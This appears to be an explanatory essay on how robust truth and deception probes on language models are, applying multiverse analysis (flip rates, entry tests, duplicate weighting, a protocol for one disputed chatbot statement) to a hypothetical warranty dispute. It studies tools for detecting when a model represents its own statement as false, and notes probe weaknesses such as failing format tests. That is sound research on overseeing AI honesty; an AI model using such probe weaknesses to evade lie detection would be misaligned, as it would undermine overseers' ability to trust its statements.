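| Performance measure | 59.4% |
| Method of disabling parts of the network | 70.1% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Circuit size, with size also left out of the claim | 27.1% |

The performance measure was the most influential of the seven choices, but standardizing it reduced the flip rate by less than a fifth. A protocol that fixes only the pooling rule and leaves the other choices to the expert may also leave most of the flip rate in place.

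Mahale proposes a simple acceptance rule. The analyst picks a tolerance α and accepts a claim only if

modal share ≥ 1 − α

At a tolerance of 20 percent, the loosest considered, at least 80 percent of the specifications must agree. The circuits fell far short of this. A simplified version with only two possible statements, which is closer to a probe's choice between "true" and "false", also failed. Its modal share was 72.9 percent, and its flip rate was 39.5 percent, out of a maximum of about 50 percent for two statements. In the warranty example, the full set of 100 specifications would also fail, but the averaging specifications alone would pass even at a tolerance of 5 percent.

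Mahale's figures need some care because 52 percent of the 15,840 specifications produced no circuit and dropped out. One performance measure lost 0.3 percent of its specifications and another lost 78 percent, so the first made up about half of the final set instead of the planned quarter. Mahale disclosed the problem before starting the main run and did not adjust for it afterwards. A different mix of remaining specifications could have changed both the flip rate and the most common claim.

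A combined flip rate can be misleading. Mahale drew random circuits of the same sizes as the real ones and ran them through the same program. The random circuits had a flip rate of 67.7 percent, which made the real ones look less stable. But any random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touched every component of the model and produced the same statement, which lowered the random flip rate. Among circuits of equal size, the real ones had a flip rate of 27.5 percent and the random ones 42.3 percent. Agreement between probe specifications can be misleading in a similar way. If every specification's threshold were low enough to flag any reply, the specifications would agree perfectly, but a court would learn nothing from their agreement.

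The study covers one model and one task. Mahale has preregistered a replication on Pythia-160m, another small model, but had not run it when the paper appeared. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) gives some reason to expect instability elsewhere. Across three tasks on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, small changes to the data or settings often produced very different circuits.

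Truth probes could well be more stable than circuits. Nobody knows the correct circuit, so an analyst can't easily discard the specifications that get it wrong. With probes, an analyst can test each specification on statements known to be true or false and drop those that do badly. The acceptance rule doesn't include such a check, so specifications that share a flaw could agree 96 percent of the time and pass the rule with the wrong verdict.

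### The missing study of truth probes

No published study seems to have measured the flip rate of truth probes on individual statements. Natarajan and colleagues came closest to a multiverse analysis by training 2,000 deception probes, but they analyzed how well each probe ranked a set of replies, not its verdicts on individual replies.

Researchers often run a grid of probes and then report one. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes a search over ten instruction pairs and every layer of two Qwen models. The researchers kept the eighth pair at layer 47 for one model and the third pair at layer 20 for the other. Selecting one combination per model is a sensible way to build a detector, but a multiverse analysis would also need the verdicts from the other combinations.

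A researcher could start with the responses and code that von Klinski and colleagues released for eight published probes, but would have to choose a threshold for each probe. If six of the eight classified a response as a lie and two did not, that response's flip rate would be 0.43. Averaging this rate over thousands of responses would give the first estimate of how often published designs disagree about a single output. It wouldn't show which choices caused the disagreement, because the eight designs differ in several ways at once.

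### Who decides which specifications are defensible

Steegen and colleagues accept that listing the reasonable options is subjective, and researchers with different views can build different multiverses. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, give an example from research on teenagers. In 2019, Orben and Przybylski ran specification curves on three datasets and concluded that digital technology use had only a small association with well-being. Twenge and colleagues doubted some of their choices, ran their own curves on the same datasets and found a substantial negative association for girls who used social media.

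The same could easily happen in the warranty case. The customer must prove her allegation, so disagreement among probes helps the shop. Its expert therefore has a reason to argue for a long list of specifications, and the customer's expert for a short list of those that return "false". Simonsohn and colleagues argue that selective reporting is harder to hide with a whole family of analyses than with a single one, but an expert could still try several grids in private and present the most favorable.

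*Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* (2025) recommends having a group of researchers choose the options, since a single analyst can still add or omit options selectively. In a dispute, the group could consist of experts from both sides and at least one neutral expert. Bertran and colleagues suggest using AI analysts to generate specifications at scale, and want the exact prompts disclosed. This would make a large grid easy to produce, but someone would still have to judge which specifications were sound.

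The experts may not need to agree on one list. Critics of the hurricane study argued over which storms to include and whether to control for property damage. Simonsohn and colleagues kept the original study's approach to both and found that changing almost any of the other, more arbitrary choices made the effect nonsignificant. Readers could therefore reject the finding without deciding whether the critics were right.

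The experts in the warranty case could likewise report results separately for the customer's list, the shop's list and the specifications that appear on both. If 90 percent of the specifications on each list give "false", it doesn't matter whose list is better. If 90 percent on the customer's list do but only 30 percent on the shop's, the court learns that the verdict depends on which probes are valid, and can question the experts about the specifications that only one of them accepts.

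### Padding the grid with weak specifications

A large grid may still consist mostly of bad analyses. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, describe a recent dispute over a multiverse with 3.6 billion specifications. Ganslmeier and Vlandas had concluded from it that findings in political science were not robust. Auspurg replied that many of the specifications were poorly justified, some because they violated the statistical method's assumptions, and that removing most of the unjustified ones made the estimates more stable. Linde and colleagues also quote a critic who calls this kind of analysis "manufacturing of doubt".

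It would be easy to make a probe finding look less robust by adding uninformative probes. Suppose the shop's expert adds 60 probes that are no better than a coin flip to the original 100, and half of them give "false". The modal share falls from 0.70 to 0.63 and the flip rate rises from 0.46 to 0.51, although the new probes provide no information about the statement.

An entry test is the obvious remedy. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) uses a definition that would work for probes. Let *f*₀ be a reference probe with satisfactory accuracy. Another probe *f* enters the set if

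error(*f*) ≤ error(*f*₀) + ε

where both errors come from the same labeled test statements. If the reference probe is wrong about 8 percent of them and ε is 3 percentage points, a probe that is wrong about 10 percent gets in and one that is wrong about 12 percent doesn't. Bell and colleagues used a simpler rule in one of their machine-learning studies. They dropped every training run with a training accuracy below 99 percent, which removed more than half of 224 runs.

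The experts would have to agree on ε before seeing the disputed statement's results, since each could otherwise choose a value that excludes the other's probes. They would also need enough test statements. With only 200, an error rate of 10 percent has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so which of two similar probes was included would depend largely on chance.

The choice of test statements probably matters more than ε. For example, five of the training designs that von Klinski and colleagues compared would pass an entry test based on their persona data with different instructions, but only one of those five would pass if the entry test were based on their format test. *The Truth Was Never Gone* recommends training truth probes on both honest and deceptive contexts when labeled deceptive examples are available. The entry test should also cover both, because probes that agree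 in honest contexts can give opposite rankings in deceptive ones.

A specification needs more than accuracy to be relevant. Saraceno and Calcagnì (2026), in *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis*, require all specifications to estimate the same quantity, or at least comparable ones. Otherwise, two results may differ only because the specifications address different questions. Rohrer and colleagues cite a project in which many teams analyzed the same data and reached varied results. A later reanalysis found much less variation when it included only analyses that plausibly addressed the same question.

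In the warranty case, this rule would exclude deception probes and probes that read a follow-up question, because neither directly measures whether the model represented the statement as false while producing it. Either might provide useful evidence, but the experts should report it separately. If they mixed deception probes with truth probes, a statement that was false but not deceptive could produce a high flip rate even if every probe worked perfectly.

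### Counting near-duplicates

Even a grid of accurate, relevant probes can give a distorted result if it contains many versions of the same probe. In the example, 50 specifications average over the reply. Suppose the customer's expert also runs each of them at the layers immediately before and after its original layer, and the verdicts stay the same. That makes 150 averaging specifications, of which 144 give "false". The overall count is then 166 "false", 24 "true" and 10 undecided, so the modal share rises from 0.70 to 0.83. The finding now passes Mahale's rule at a tolerance of 20 percent, though nobody has learned anything new. If the shop's expert had tripled the final-token specifications instead, the modal share would have fallen to 0.57.

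Simonsohn and colleagues' rule against redundant specifications should prevent the crudest cases. For example, they say that an analyst who could transform a variable with either log(*x* + 1) or log(*x* + 1.1) should include only one. It is less clear whether layers 20 and 21 are redundant, or layers 20 and 24.

Weighting offers a partial solution. If averaging and the final token each get half of the total weight, however many specifications use them, the weighted share for "false" is

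0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.44 = 0.70

both before and after the expert adds the extra layers. Rewolinski and colleagues also allow weights that favor the choices analysts consider more defensible. Any weighting still depends on how the experts group the options. If they treated "all tokens", "all but the last five" and "the last four" as three separate rules, averaging would get three quarters of the weight and the final token one quarter.

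The experts could instead use the data to look for duplicate specifications, by comparing their verdicts on replies known to be true or false. They should compare mistakes, since any two accurate probes will agree about most replies. If two specifications are wrong about nearly all the same replies, counting both adds little. The experts could then keep one specification from each such group and also publish the unweighted result, so that the court can see how much the grouping mattered.

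### Why a 70 percent majority is not a 70 percent probability

The share of specifications that give "false" depends on which ones the researchers include. If 70 of 100 give "false", that doesn't mean there is about a 70 percent probability that the model represented the statement as false. Rohrer and colleagues, drawing on a survey of multiverse charts, call this misreading an "illusion of probability". The specifications aren't independent pieces of evidence, and they aren't a random sample from a population in which most are correct.

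A majority can also be wrong because the specifications share a weakness. Four of the five training designs fail the format test, so in a multiverse built from them, a large majority of specifications could label a correct answer "false" when it is in a prohibited format.

One alternative is to treat every verdict in the multiverse as possible, however rare. This avoids the mistake, but a single odd probe could then leave the verdict open even if the other 99 agreed. The approach makes sense only if the experts would defend every specification in the grid, which is another reason to test specifications strictly before including them.

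Statistical methods can correct for the number of specifications and the correlations between them. Vesely and Andreella (2026), in *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)*, extend PIMA, which tests an effect under every specification. The method randomly flips the signs of the data's contributions to each test statistic many times to simulate the results expected if there were no effect. The flips are coordinated across specifications, so the simulated results keep the correlations between specifications. The method can then test whether at least one specification shows a real effect, give a minimum for how many do, and identify which ones. An analyst can choose a specification after seeing the results, because the corrected *p*-value allows for that choice.

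These methods need a sample of observations, but a dispute over one statement provides only one. The experts can still apply the same reasoning by running the whole grid on other replies from the chatbot. Suppose they have 300 honest replies about warranties, and for 6 of them at least 70 percent of the specifications give "false". Counting the disputed reply, the chance of seeing such a large majority for an honest reply is about 7/301, or 2.3 percent. This figure allows for correlations between specifications, since every honest reply goes through the same grid. It is valid only if the disputed reply, if honest, would be comparable to the other 300.

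The experts could learn more by also testing known falsehoods. If 120 of 300 known falsehoods also get a majority of at least 70 percent, a majority that large is 20 times as common among them as among honest replies. It would be almost useless as evidence if half of the honest replies reached it.

This comparison also corrects for an expert's choice of a favorite specification. Suppose the disputed reply looks more false than 99 percent of the honest replies under that specification. If 45 of the 300 honest replies look at least that false under some specification in the grid, the corrected figure is about 15 percent rather than 1 percent.

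### A design for one disputed statement

The experts in the warranty case could combine these replies as follows:

1. **Agree on the question.** They might ask whether the model represented "The warranty covers water damage" as false while writing it. This limits the grid to truth probes that read the reply itself.
2. **List the options.** Each expert proposes training sets, layers, pooling rules, probe types and thresholds, with a reason for each. They mark the ones that only one side accepts, and register the list together with all the rules below.
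3. **Collect known replies.** A neutral laboratory puts warranty questions to the same version of the chatbot. The collection should include true replies, known falsehoods, and honest mistakes caused by wrong instructions. The laboratory uses one half to set thresholds and run entry tests, and keeps the other half for the final comparison.
4. **Apply the entry tests.** The laboratory drops specifications that make too many errors on any kind of reply, and publishes how many it dropped for each option. If it dropped 5 percent of the averaging specifications and 80 percent of the final-token ones, the survivors would mostly reflect one pooling rule.
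5. **Deal with duplicates.** It groups specifications that make the same mistakes, and weights the groups by the registered rule.
6. **Run the disputed reply.** The laboratory trains each surviving specification 20 times on random subsets of its training data. If fewer than 18 of the 20 versions agree, it records the specification as undecided.
7. **Compare with the known replies.** It runs the same grid on the half it kept back and counts how many honest replies and known falsehoods get as large a majority as the disputed one.

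The sixth step adapts self-consistency, a measure Singh and Castillo used to study how stable a prediction is when the training sample changes. Without this step, a flip rate would mix real differences between specifications with chance variation in the training data.

The report should give the flip rate and the modal share, and break the verdicts down by each choice. Linde and colleagues argue that researchers should always interpret results together with the choices behind them, and they propose a chart that shows only the most influential choices. For the 100 specifications in the example, that chart would probably begin with the pooling rule.

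If the verdicts split that way, the experts should not offer the overall 70 percent as their finding. They could check whether averaging or the final token had worked better on the known warranty replies. If averaging had been clearly more accurate, they would have a good argument for relying on its 96 percent, especially if the registered rules had specified how to use such a difference. If the two had done equally well, the experts should report that the probe results are inconclusive about whether the model represented the statement as false.
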